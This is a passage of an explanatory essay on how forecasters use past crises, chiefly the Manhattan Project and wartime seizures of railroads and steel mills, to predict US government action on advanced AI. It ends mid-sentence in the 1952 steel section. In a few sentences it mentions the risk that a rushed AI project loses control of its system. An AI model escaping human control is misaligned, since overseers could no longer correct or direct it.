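# Historical analogies used to predict US government behavior toward advanced AI

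## How scenario writers argue from past crises to future AI policy

People who forecast the development of advanced AI usually also have to forecast when the US government will start to treat it as urgent, and what it will then do. Many writers infer this from how the government behaved in earlier emergencies. The episodes they draw on most often are the Manhattan Project, the space program that followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, the laws Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the bank rescues of 2008, and the COVID-19 pandemic. Their conclusions range from light rules for AI companies to a state takeover of them.

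Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the question prominent in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. One essay, *IV. The Project*, predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, although definitions vary. In his timetable, the mood in Washington turns somber around 2026 or 2027, and officials begin to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. The project starts between late 2026 and 2028. The leading companies merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred core researchers move to a secure location, and Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power. By 2030 the country has superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans.

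Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive": he expects a government AGI project whether or not anybody likes it. Yet in much of the essay he argues that the government ought to take charge, because startups cannot protect their models from Chinese spies and no chief executive should privately command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. These reasons support a prediction only if officials come to share them, and he offers little beyond his own confidence that they will. His prediction therefore depends mainly on precedents. He recalls that the government took up the atomic bomb once doubting scientists had come around to it, and that the country shut down within weeks in March 2020. He expects the same pattern with AGI, long neglect followed by sudden effort. He also has a financial interest in the subject. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*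 (2024), identified him as an AI investor.

He uses the atomic bomb to convey the urgency of his forecast, but looks mainly to defense contracting as a model for the project's legal form. He thinks the military is unlikely to employ the companies' researchers directly, and expects something closer to the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between cloud providers, AI companies and the government. In a note he concedes that this would give private firms an unprecedented role in a weapon of mass destruction, since they help make parts of nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one.

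Ten months later Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the government and a fictional company, OpenBrain. In late 2026 the Department of Defense quietly expands its contracts with the company. In February 2027 the president reads a memo whose options run up to full nationalization, but he holds off. Chinese spies then steal OpenBrain's newest model, and military and intelligence personnel join the company's security team. In May the contract starts to require security clearances. In August the White House draws up a contingency plan to take rival companies' datacenters under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president prioritize government orders and direct or fund production for national defense. A leaked memo in October leads to an Oversight Committee of officials and executives. The story then has two endings.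 In the one where OpenBrain slows down, the president uses the DPA in November to shut down five competitors' AGI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

*AI 2027* is more tentative than its dated timeline suggests. It describes much of its scenario as guesswork, and a notice added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year for AGI, with medians somewhat later. In the notes, Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that seizing datacenters would become a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the rival chief executives resisted, so the president in the story first wins them over with places in the merged project. Scott Alexander, one of the five authors, wrote in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the group does not expect full nationalization. He expects intense pressure on the government to step in once AI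 masters hacking, and he groups the AI companies of that future with uranium miners and Middle Eastern fertilizer factories, which governments watch because their products can be turned into weapons. This analogy points to surveillance and controls rather than a government laboratory like Los Alamos.

### Why writers reach for precedent

Scenario writers have little besides past crises to help them predict when the government will act, because no state has ever faced AGI. Kokotajlo and colleagues could extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores for the technical part of their scenario, up to the end of 2026, but there are no such trends for cabinet decisions. They compare their task to predicting how a third world war would go in 2027, and consider it even harder because superhuman AI departs further from past case studies.

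A dated scenario needs a specific act by a specific office in a specific month, such as a DPA plan for datacenters in August 2027 rather than a general statement that officials are worried. Writers find such acts in statutes and history. AI 2027 makes the Pentagon's contract with OpenBrain an Other Transaction Authority agreement, a flexible type of federal contract, but states in a note that the writers were "not at all confident" in this choice and made it for the sake of concreteness. This false precision is useful because readers can check a concrete prediction years later, though they may remember the prediction without the caveat.

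Besides drawing on precedent, Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis move by move, and took comments from more than a hundred readers. Such exercises bring out moves that a lone writer would miss. They still draw on history, though, since a player deciding what a president would do will presumably think of what presidents have done.

Scenario writers' guesses have consequences outside fiction. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a report on a forecasting workshop with eleven forecasters and policy experts, says that several researchers already base their recommendations on the assumption that a government AI project is quite plausible. It also warns that overconfident claims that an American project is imminent could lead other countries to launch their own.

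### The argument in four steps

The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) fits the historical kind well. An analogical argument cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that some further similarity exists, and the support can be strong or weak but does not amount to proof. Applied to a past crisis and to AI, the argument has four steps, and Aschenbrenner's use of the atomic bomb goes through all of them:

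1. The writer picks a source case, the past episode from which to predict. Here it is the American effort to build the bomb.
2. The writer names a feature that the source case shares with AI: a technology of decisive military value, which a few scientists saw coming before officials did.
3. The writer states the outcome in the source case. The government dawdled and then launched a crash program.
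4. The writer transfers that outcome to AI. Washington will dawdle over AGI and then launch a crash program.

*Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) calls the result of the last step a candidate inference, a fact that a person posits about the new case by carrying over the structure of the old one. The inference is tentative because each step can go wrong.

Suppose that a dam burst in March 1994 and that Congress created a federal dam inspectorate five months later. From this, a scenario writer predicts that Congress will create a federal AI inspectorate five months after an AI agent blacks out a regional power grid.

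A scenario writer may choose an unrepresentative past crisis. For example, a writer might cite one dam failure, remembered because a law followed it, when four other dams had burst in the previous thirty years and Congress had done nothing about any of them. Politicians who argue from history also tend to settle on the first similar case they think of.

Two crises may share a feature that did not cause the government's response to the first. A burst dam and a blackout caused by an AI company are both sudden and visible. But suppose Congress moved fast in 1994 because the government owned the dam and no private owner lobbied against the bill. Then suddenness did not produce the law, and Congress might not move as fast after the blackout, because the AI company has lobbyists who could oppose a bill.

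The writer may also have the outcome wrong. Congress voted after five months, but suppose the bill had sat in committee since an earlier accident and inspectors did not begin regular work until 1998. Then five months is only how long Congress took to vote on a finished draft.

Even if the writer gets all of this right, the analogy can still fail, because AI may differ from dams in some way that blocks the outcome. A dam stays the same while inspectors learn about it, but an AI company replaces its models every few months. Many public agencies employ engineers who understand dams, whereas most people able to inspect the companies developing the most capable AI systems might already work for them. Better archives would correct the record of the vote and the inspectors, but whether the analogy holds for AI would still be a judgment about a situation nobody has seen.

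This kind of reasoning is not specific to AI. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* discusses critics of the Trump administration who compare the war in Ukraine to the Allies' surrender of the Sudetenland to Nazi Germany. They argue that Russia's assurances will prove as worthless as Hitler's did. The article borrows the term "analogical explanation" from Yuen Foong Khong, a scholar of foreign-policy decisions, for using past cases to understand new ones and predict the results of an action. It argues that the logic and weaknesses are the same whether a person is choosing where to take a date to dinner or deciding whether to invade Iraq.

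### Two measures of speed

Claims that the government moves "slowly" or "overnight" often mix up two intervals. The warning lag is the time between the first credible warning to officials and full-scale government action. The trigger lag is the time between the event that changed officials' minds and the first major law, order or commitment of money. If engineers had told officials in 1985 that the invented dam was unsafe, the warning lag would be thirteen years, ending when regular inspections began in 1998, and the trigger lag would be five months.

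Aschenbrenner's two main precedents involve different kinds of delay. The weeks he remembers from the Covid crisis in the spring of 2020 are close to a trigger lag, while the roughly two years between Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to the president and the full-scale bomb effort of December 1941 are a warning lag. Because the two periods are measured from different starting points, comparing them doesn't show that governments have become faster.

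The event that changes officials' minds is often a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that moves a problem to the top of the political agenda. But a secret intelligence report can also change a president's mind. Aschenbrenner expects a mixture of the two to change officials' minds about AGI, through steady gains in capability, a frightening demonstration such as an AI that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems, and perhaps the discovery of Chinese infiltration in the leading labs.

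Forecasters can use a past trigger lag to estimate how long after a shock a law will pass, but not when the shock will come. Aschenbrenner's "26/27" comes from his projection of AI capabilities, and he uses historical precedents to argue that the government will move fast once it is frightened. If the capabilities arrive later or frighten fewer people than he expects, his date will be too early even if he has read the history correctly.

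The warning lag is also hard to measure because its starting point is unclear. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain shows its new model to the National Security Council and the Pentagon in February 2027, nine months before the forced consolidation of the industry in November. But the Senate had already held major hearings on AI in 2023, as Aschenbrenner points out, and counting from then gives a lag of more than four years. The scenario's trigger lag is less open to dispute because the leak and the formation of the Oversight Committee fall in the same month. In real AI policy, the warning lag doesn't end until full-scale action happens, so measuring it today gives only a minimum.

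### Forms of intervention

How quickly the government acts does not indicate what it will do. Its options can be ranked roughly from least to most state control.

| Form of intervention | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Accepts promises that it cannot enforce in court | The commitments that AI labs made to the White House in 2023 |
| Regulation | Sets binding rules for private firms | Export controls on advanced AI chips |
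| Contract or subsidy | Pays a firm and gains influence through the terms | The Pentagon's purchases from Boeing |
| Ownership stake | Buys part of a firm | The Treasury's purchases of bank shares in 2008 |
| Legal compulsion | Orders an unwilling firm to supply something | The use of the DPA that the Pentagon threatened against the AI company Anthropic in February 2026 |
| Government-led project | Decides when development starts and stops, and acquires the final system | The Manhattan Project |
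| Nationalization | Takes over ownership and control of a firm or its key assets | The option that the president turns down in *AI 2027* |

The order is only rough. A contract can give officials more say than a regulation does, and shares without votes give them almost none.

Government-led projects need the most careful definition, because governments often run projects through private contractors. Under the workshop report's strict test, the government must decide whether and when to start or stop developing the model, and must acquire the finished model and so decide whether and how to deploy it. A project fails the test if the company keeps the model, even if the White House receives daily reports on the training run and may halt it. A law requiring companies to hand over a copy of any militarily important model also fails, because the companies still choose what to build. The report's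 routes to a government-led project include a consortium of labs, a single contractor, a government laboratory, nationalization of a company midway through the work, and legal compulsion. One episode can therefore fit several rows of the table, and in that case the row with the most state control describes it.

By this test Aschenbrenner's project is government-led, even if its contracts resemble Boeing's, because he puts the government in charge of both development and military use. *AI 2027* is harder to classify. Its Oversight Committee decides whether to slow down, but company executives sit on the committee alongside officials, and in the slowdown ending it splits 6–4. *AI 2027* calls the November consolidation "a form of soft nationalization", a phrase that usually means growing government control over AI companies through contracts, rules and oversight, without a change of ownership.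 The scenario goes further, since five companies lose most of their computing power for nominal payments, which is at least legal compulsion.

The threat against Anthropic shows why it is useful to separate what officials say from what they do. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, recounts that on February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the dispute ended with the government designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. A forecaster would classify the case as compulsion based on the threat, but as a penalty against a supplier based on the outcome.

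Each case below is described by its warning lag, its trigger lag and its form of intervention, meaning the step the government completed. The Manhattan Project comes first because Aschenbrenner and many of his readers have it in mind when they imagine the government taking charge of AGI.

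## The Manhattan Project, 1939–1946

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that neutrons can split uranium nuclei. Physicists soon realized that the fragments might give off enough neutrons to split more nuclei, and that an unchecked chain reaction would cause an enormous explosion. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in the United States, feared that Germany would build a bomb first. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy*, he and his fellow émigrés Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt and urged Albert Einstein to sign it. Einstein signed on August 2, 1939, according to Milestone Documents' *The Manhattan Project*.

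The letter took ten weeks to reach the president. Gosling (2010) recounts in *The Manhattan Project*, an official Department of Energy history, that the economist Alexander Sachs briefed Roosevelt on October 11. Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about the cost, but he came around over breakfast the next morning. He set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, and it met on October 21. On November 1 the committee advised the government to buy graphite and uranium oxide for Szilard and Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist, who were trying to produce a chain reaction at Columbia University. The first payment, $6,000, followed in February 1940.

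For the next year and a half, the government's part stayed small, and private foundations paid for most of the work. But scientists gained better access to the president. In June 1940, with France about to fall, Vannevar Bush, who headed a private research foundation, won Roosevelt's approval for a National Defense Research Committee in less than ten minutes. The committee, which did not depend on the military for funds, took over the uranium work.

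Bush wanted evidence that uranium research would be useful in the coming war, but for a long time nobody could provide it. Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at Berkeley, complained in early 1941 that the work was moving too slowly. Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. The reviewers reported in May that a bomb was possible, but certainly not before 1945, and a second panel in July could not promise any immediate applications.

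A few days after the second report, Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard, received a draft report from a British group codenamed the MAUD Committee. The British scientists gave specifics the American reviewers had not. They estimated that ten kilograms of purified uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that splits most readily, would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, and that it could be ready in about two years.

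Bush took these findings to Roosevelt on October 9, 1941. The president told him to move as fast as possible on research but not to start production without further permission. In November a third American review put the cost of separating enough uranium-235 at $50–100 million. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, and on January 19, 1942, Roosevelt returned Bush's report with a handwritten "OK" and advised Bush to keep it in his own safe.

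The Army took over the construction work in the summer of 1942 and in September put Leslie Groves, the engineer who had overseen the Pentagon's construction, in command of the whole project. On December 28 Roosevelt approved full-scale plants. Scientists tested the first bomb in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, and American aircraft dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, and a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the project the following January.

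The sums in Gosling's history grew slowly at first and then very fast:

| Date | Purpose | Money |
|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | Materials for Fermi and Szilard | $6,000 |
| December 1941 | Lawrence's work on separating uranium | $400,000 |
| Mid-1942 | The Army's share of the proposed 1943 budget | about $54 million |
| December 1942 | Full-scale plants | $500 million |
| End of the war | Total spent | about $2.2 billion |

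### How long the government took

The warning lag starts on October 11, 1939, when Sachs told Roosevelt what was in Einstein's letter. Its end depends on what counts as full-scale action. Aschenbrenner ends it in December 1941, but Roosevelt had not yet lifted his limit on production, and the government released only hundreds of thousands of dollars that month. Gosling considers the essential pieces in place by January 19, 1942, which gives a lag of 27 months. If the lag runs until the president approved the factories in December 1942, it is 38 months. December 1942 fits the definition better, because until then the government had paid for research and planning but had not committed itself to building a bomb.

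The trigger lag was shorter. The MAUD draft changed Bush's and Conant's minds in mid-July 1941, and Roosevelt gave his written approval six months later. Roosevelt had told Bush to hurry two months before Pearl Harbor, and Bush had sent him the November cost estimate ten days before the attack, so counting from Pearl Harbor, which gives a lag of six weeks, would start too late. The war mattered because it removed the limits on money. Gosling writes that by the spring of 1942 the project had gone from too little money and no deadlines to plenty of money and too little time.

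The trigger was a secret foreign document that a handful of officials read, so the case has no focusing event in the usual sense. Congress held no hearings and passed no law before the government committed to the project. After Hiroshima, the Atomic Energy Act took almost a year, although the government already owned the bombs and the plants. The project's speed is therefore evidence of how fast a president could act in secret during a world war, while legislation in peacetime was much slower.

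### A government project with private contractors

The Manhattan Project meets the strict test for a government-led project. Officials decided when to start, which methods to pursue and when to drop one, and the government acquired the finished weapons. Their control was incomplete, though. In November 1942 Groves and the scientific committee discovered that Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, was building the first experimental reactor under a university grandstand in the middle of the city without telling them. Groves spent several days checking that it was safe before letting the work continue.

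Private companies did much of the building. As soon as Groves took command, he began trying to recruit DuPont, the chemical manufacturer, to build and run the plutonium works. He appealed to the managers' patriotism and told them that the president gave the project high priority. The managers hesitated because nobody yet knew whether a chain reaction would work, and they thought mass-producing plutonium by 1945 was unlikely. Groves told DuPont to start design and construction on December 1, 1942, one day before Fermi's reactor in Chicago first ran. DuPont asked for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the government owned the plant. Under similar terms, Union Carbide operated a uranium plant in Tennessee and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

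The government left DuPont and Union Carbide in private hands but used coercive powers to obtain materials and land. Groves secured a high priority rating that put his orders for scarce materials ahead of others, a wartime forerunner of the powers now in the Defense Production Act, and the government forced homeowners off the land it wanted for the sites. According to a history from Idaho National Laboratory, the government also bought 1,250 tons of uranium ore from the Belgian owner of a mine in the Congo, which left the project with most of the uranium then in the United States.

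The closest thing to nationalization came after the war. The 1946 act made the Atomic Energy Commission the sole owner of fissionable material and of the plants that made it in quantity, and private companies could not own power reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. Aschenbrenner promises that private firms will have their turn with superintelligence, and points out that civilian nuclear power flourished in private hands in the 1960s and 1970s. But those firms had to wait most of a decade for the right to own a reactor, which would be a long delay for an AI company with paying customers.

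This arrangement depended on secrecy. Groves could count on money as long as the White House backed him, and Gosling writes that Groves could make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* reports that the project directly employed more than 125,000 people at its peak, and many of them learned what they had been making from the radio after Hiroshima.

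Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project during his few months as vice president in 1945, but his predecessor, Henry Wallace, did. Wallace was briefed on uranium in July 1941 and then joined the group that set the project's policy. Aschenbrenner therefore overstates the secrecy at the top of the executive branch when he writes that even the vice president did not know. He uses the claim to argue that the Senate should confirm the leaders of an AGI project. The error does not undermine that argument, since Congress as a whole did not know what it was paying for.

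### Consensus, delay and a sudden rush

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner concludes from these events that scientists reach a consensus first and the government then acts late and all at once.

Aschenbrenner is right that the project was delayed. Fermi said in 1939 that there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb", and Szilard thought that sluggish officials had delayed the project by at least a year. But Aschenbrenner dates the British conclusion that a bomb was inevitable to March 1941 and has the American committee ignoring the report until December. This does not match Gosling's official history, in which the decisive draft reached Bush and Conant in July and they began acting on it at once. Aschenbrenner's complaint fits Briggs's Uranium Committee better, since a leading physicist told Bush that spring that the committee was too slow.

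American reviewers were still lukewarm about the bomb in July 1941, and Bush went to the president before the next review was finished. He relied on scientists whom he and Roosevelt already trusted for an estimate of how much uranium a bomb needed, how long it would take to build and whether an airplane could carry it. If AI follows this pattern, surveys of researchers will be less useful to a forecaster than knowing whether someone with access to the president has a costed plan. An official who believes that AGI is coming but cannot say what $100 billion would buy is in roughly Bush's position in May 1941.

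The government committed to the atomic bomb in stages. Gosling concludes that "no single decision created the American atomic bomb project", and that the approval of December 1942 followed from smaller commitments going back to 1939. The project was also one of several war programs, and the B-29 bomber cost more, about $3 billion, as Aschenbrenner and the Veterans Breakfast Club history note. The Manhattan Project is good evidence that the government will spend heavily on an unproven technology when its leaders fear a rival, but poor evidence that it will reorganize the whole economy around such a technology.

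### From forecast to official proposal

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner published his essays, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on China, made its leading recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such an effort, people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before Aschenbrenner brought it into the mainstream.

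The commissioners' proposals were more modest than the label. They asked Congress for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and datacenter companies, and asked the defense secretary to give the industry's supplies the top priority rating. Both steps have wartime counterparts in Groves's contracts and priority orders. But the commissioners did not ask for a government laboratory, government ownership of the finished system or control over when companies train their models. Without these, the program would be a subsidy rather than a government-led project. The Commission can only advise. Soon afterwards, Katzke and Futerman (2025) observed in *The Manhattan Trap* that the idea of racing to superintelligence had not yet significantly changed US military or industrial policy, which still aimed at a general technological lead over China.

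On November 24, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, that called for a national effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy, which descends from the Atomic Energy Commission, runs the mission. It is meant to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a single platform on which AI systems can speed up research. The order gave officials 60 days to list at least twenty scientific challenges and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them.

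The Genesis Mission has little in common with the Manhattan Project in money or powers. Roosevelt approved half a billion dollars on one day in 1942. Trump's order contains no money, and its execution depends on whatever funds Congress appropriates. The order gives the Department of Energy no power to take over computing capacity, merge companies or decide when they develop new models. It provides for partnerships with companies, on terms that protect data and intellectual property. The product is a research tool rather than AGI. The Genesis Mission therefore belongs with contracts and subsidies as a form of intervention, and a scenario writer who counts it as the start of Aschenbrenner's project would be relying on the order's preamble rather than its provisions.

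### What the same effort would cost today

The cost of the Manhattan Project can be compared with that of an AI effort by applying the project's peak share of GDP to the present economy. Aschenbrenner and other writers put that share at 0.4 percent, in the project's most expensive year. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, calculate that the same share today would be about $122 billion a year, which implies a GDP of about $30.5 trillion. Aschenbrenner's figure is about $100 billion, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

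According to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), the four companies planned about that much capital spending for the year. This is 2.4 percent of US GDP, about six times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. Some of the money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and some of it goes abroad. Even if only half went to American AI datacenters, it would still be about three times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

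In 1942 only the government would have paid for a plutonium factory. Private investors already provide more money for AI than an appropriation on the Manhattan Project's scale would, so a forecaster cannot argue that the government must step in because only it can afford the work. The project's scale also counts against Aschenbrenner's expectation that Congress will appropriate trillions, since spending even one trillion dollars at the project's peak rate would take more than eight years.

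The government could still speed up AI development by pooling the companies' computing power. Berg and Ho define an AI Manhattan Project as one that the government initiates, that consolidates private computing power, and that receives about the same share of GDP as the original Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did. They estimate that by the end of 2027 it could use the equivalent of 27 million of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. That would be enough to train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. They think the project would produce such a model about two years earlier than otherwise, and that about one of those years would come from pooling the companies' chips.

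They base their chip count on Nvidia's revenue. They start with about $99 billion of AI hardware in the United States in mid-2025, project purchases averaging $230 billion a year, and assume a single project gets most of the total. Company spending in 2026 suggests their projection may already be too low.

Berg and Ho calculate that the cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. This figure depends heavily on their assumptions that chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year and that the cluster runs at 40 percent utilization. An H100 in a server draws about 1,275 watts, so 27 million of them running at full power would need about 34 gigawatts. Berg and Ho expect the project to find the electricity, since developers already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 and officials could use the DPA to prioritize the project's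 orders.

They also assume ample money and political support from the start, and they say they are not predicting a national project. They list things that could slow one down, such as a war over Taiwan that cut off the chip supply, or the smaller test runs engineers need before a very large one. Their estimate helps a scenario writer decide what a government project could build by a given date, but not whether Washington would start one.

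### A bomb or a power supply

The clearest difference between the atomic bomb and advanced AI is commercial. In 1942 the bomb had no commercial market and no existing industry. The government was the only customer and controlled most of the uranium. To get plutonium, Groves never had to tell a company to stop serving its customers or compensate investors for closing a business. The companies that develop the most capable AI systems have customers, investors and competitors, so a president who wanted their work for the state would have to take it from them or buy it.

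Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer who replied to Aschenbrenner in 2024, thinks this makes the bomb the wrong source case. He accepts Aschenbrenner's premises that investment will grow enormously and produce AGI, and that armies will depend on AGI. But he argues that electricity would have satisfied similar premises. It spread rapidly, and no modern army can build or run its weapons without it, yet governments left most of it in private hands and bought what they needed. Tabarrok says the same of steel, explosives, computing and the internet, and regards nuclear weapons as an outlier in how much of their supply chain the state controls.

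Tabarrok argues that a government can protect a military secret without owning the industry behind it. Anyone can buy electricity and aluminum, but only a few engineers know how to turn them into a stealth bomber, so the state guards that last step. He thinks AI will work the same way, because a general model needs tools, data and instructions before it can do a particular job. He cites Aschenbrenner, who reported in 2024 that GPT-4 alone solved about 2 percent of a set of real programming problems, while an agent that gave the model software tools solved 14–23 percent. Newer models solve far more of these problems with simple tools, which weakens this evidence. But the general point still holds, because a model without access to an army's plans and equipment is of limited use to the army.

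Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would itself be a weapon, "more like nukes than the internet." He expects it to be the most powerful military weapon, at least at first, because whoever had it could quickly design new weapons and break into an enemy's systems. Supporters of his view can add that a small company can build the tools around a model in months, while training the model takes a cluster that costs billions, so a spy who copied the model would have stolen the expensive part. On this view, the state has to guard the model itself.

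Which analogy fits depends on how suddenly AI becomes militarily decisive. Katzke and Futerman, who are not responding to Tabarrok or the electricity analogy, argue that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive advantage only if its military capability jumps very quickly. If it improves gradually, rivals can keep up by building their own systems, as countries did with Industrial Revolution technologies. Gradual improvement would give the government time and reason to remain a customer, as it did with electricity. A jump would strengthen Aschenbrenner's comparison, but officials might not recognize it until a company had already made it. In 1941 the MAUD scientists could tell Bush roughly how much uranium a bomb required, but nobody today can give officials a comparable number for superintelligence.

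Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that comparing AI with electricity hides the danger, and they prefer nuclear, chemical and biological technology as models. But they reject the Manhattan Project as a model and look instead at the years after 1945, when America's monopoly gave way to a standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed. From this they expect rival states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that aims at dominance. The nuclear analogy can therefore support a prediction of either a crash program or a system of deterrence, depending on which years a writer draws on.

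### Whether the forecast could start the race

Hendrycks and colleagues object to an American AI Manhattan Project because they expect China would act to stop it before it succeeded. They describe a desert compound full of chips obtained under the Defense Production Act and staffed by leading researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese citizens. Satellites could easily find it and missiles could reach it. Germany, by contrast, could not bomb Oak Ridge or Los Alamos, and the US government kept the purpose of the sites from the public until Hiroshima, though not from Soviet spies.

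Katzke and Futerman make a fuller version of the case from the racers' own assumptions, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and act to survive. If Chinese leaders believe the same, an American project threatens their country's existence, and they have reason to stop it before it is finished. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because if China can't keep pace by stealing the work, its remaining option is to attack. Katzke and Futerman add that a rushed project would raise the risk of losing control of the system and would concentrate power in the few people who ran it.

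They also show how a belief about a rival can determine whether a government builds a dangerous technology. Suppose American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they do not, and they consider the two outcomes equally disastrous. They would build it, but they would hold back if they put China's chance at 5 percent.

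Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers mutual restraint but wants to race if the other does. In their illustration, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so restraint is the better choice whenever p is above one in nine. A smaller reward for mutual restraint would raise that threshold. But in any such game, a confident American prediction that the project is inevitable gives officials in Beijing a reason to lower their estimate of p.

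Roosevelt approved uranium research in 1939 because he would not risk Hitler's having the bomb alone, and after Pearl Harbor the mistaken fear that Germany was ahead drove the Manhattan Project. Allied investigators found in 1944 that the Germans were nowhere near a weapon, but the project continued, and scientists tested the first bomb two months after Germany surrendered. An AI project could likewise start because of a false report about China, and it might not stop when officials learned the truth.

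Aschenbrenner's forecast could still be right, since states have entered dangerous races before. The objection weakens it mainly by adding a restraint that was missing in 1942. A president who expected sabotage or war would have a strong reason to choose something less visible than a single national project. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on Katzke and Futerman, a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so such a war could also cut off the hardware that Berg and Ho's project would need.

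## Seizure and compulsion of private firms, 1917–2026

General Groves built his atomic bomb factories with companies that agreed to work for him. A president who wanted control of an AI company that refused would need a different precedent. There are many from 1917 to 1952, when the federal government seized railroads, telephone lines, coal mines, steel mills and a mail-order retailer, all of which it later returned.

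### The railroads, 1917–1920

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, railroad executives formed a board to run their competing lines as a single system. The board could not force a company to send its cars where the war effort needed them. By December, loaded freight cars stood for miles outside the eastern ports while ships waited for coal. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, told Congress on December 5 that either the companies or the president had to unify the lines. President Woodrow Wilson signed a proclamation on December 26, and the government took control of the railroads two days later.

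Wilson took control of the railroads in December 1917 under a previously unused clause in an Army spending act of August 1916, which let the president take over transportation systems in wartime. Congress set the terms in an act of March 1918. Each company received a yearly rent equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917, and the government had to return the lines within 21 months of a peace treaty.

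Treasury Secretary William McAdoo became Director General of Railroads. He raised wages, then raised freight rates by about a quarter, and in May 1918 replaced the railroad presidents with federal managers, most of them officers of the same companies. After the war, the railroad unions wanted the government to buy the lines permanently. Congress refused, and the owners regained control on March 1, 1920. The 26 months of federal control cost taxpayers roughly a billion dollars.

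The trigger lag was three weeks if the commission's report was the trigger. The warning lag was about a year, since the commission had investigated freight car shortages in the winter of 1916–17. The form of intervention is harder to classify because the government ran the railroads more completely than any AI scenario short of a merger would require, but the shareholders kept their property and received rent for it. By the definition used so far, this was an extreme case of legal compulsion rather than nationalization.

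### Seizures to stop strikes

Later presidents used the same method on a smaller scale, usually to keep production going during a labor dispute.

| Business | Period of government control | Reason | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone and telegraph companies | August 1918–July 1919 | Wartime control and a threatened strike | Joint resolution of Congress |
| North American Aviation's California plant | June–July 1941 | Strike | The president's own powers |
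| Montgomery Ward, a retailer | Spring 1944, and December 1944–October 1945 | The company's defiance of a federal labor board | War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 |
| Soft-coal mines | May 1946–June 1947 | Strike | War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 |
| Railroads | August 1950–May 1952 | Threatened strike | Army spending act of 1916 |
| Steel mills | April–June 1952 | Threatened strike | The president's own powers |

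Montgomery Ward's chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to leave his Chicago office, so soldiers carried him out. In most seizures, though, an official announced that the government was in charge, the usual managers kept running the business, and the workers went back to their jobs.

These seizures worked because the government wanted the business to keep making what it already made. A steel executive in 1952 could follow federal orders by doing what he had done the week before. In most AI scenarios, the government instead wants a company to stop training a model, share it with rivals, or remove limits on its use. The table is therefore better evidence that presidents will issue such orders than that the orders would work at an AI company.

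### Truman and the steel mills

In late 1951 the steelworkers' union and the steel companies could not agree on a new contract. With the country fighting in Korea, President Harry Truman sent the dispute to a federal wage board, and the union postponed its strike while the board worked. In March 1952 the board recommended a raise, but the companies would not pay it unless the government let them charge much more for steel. The union then called a strike for just after midnight on April 9.

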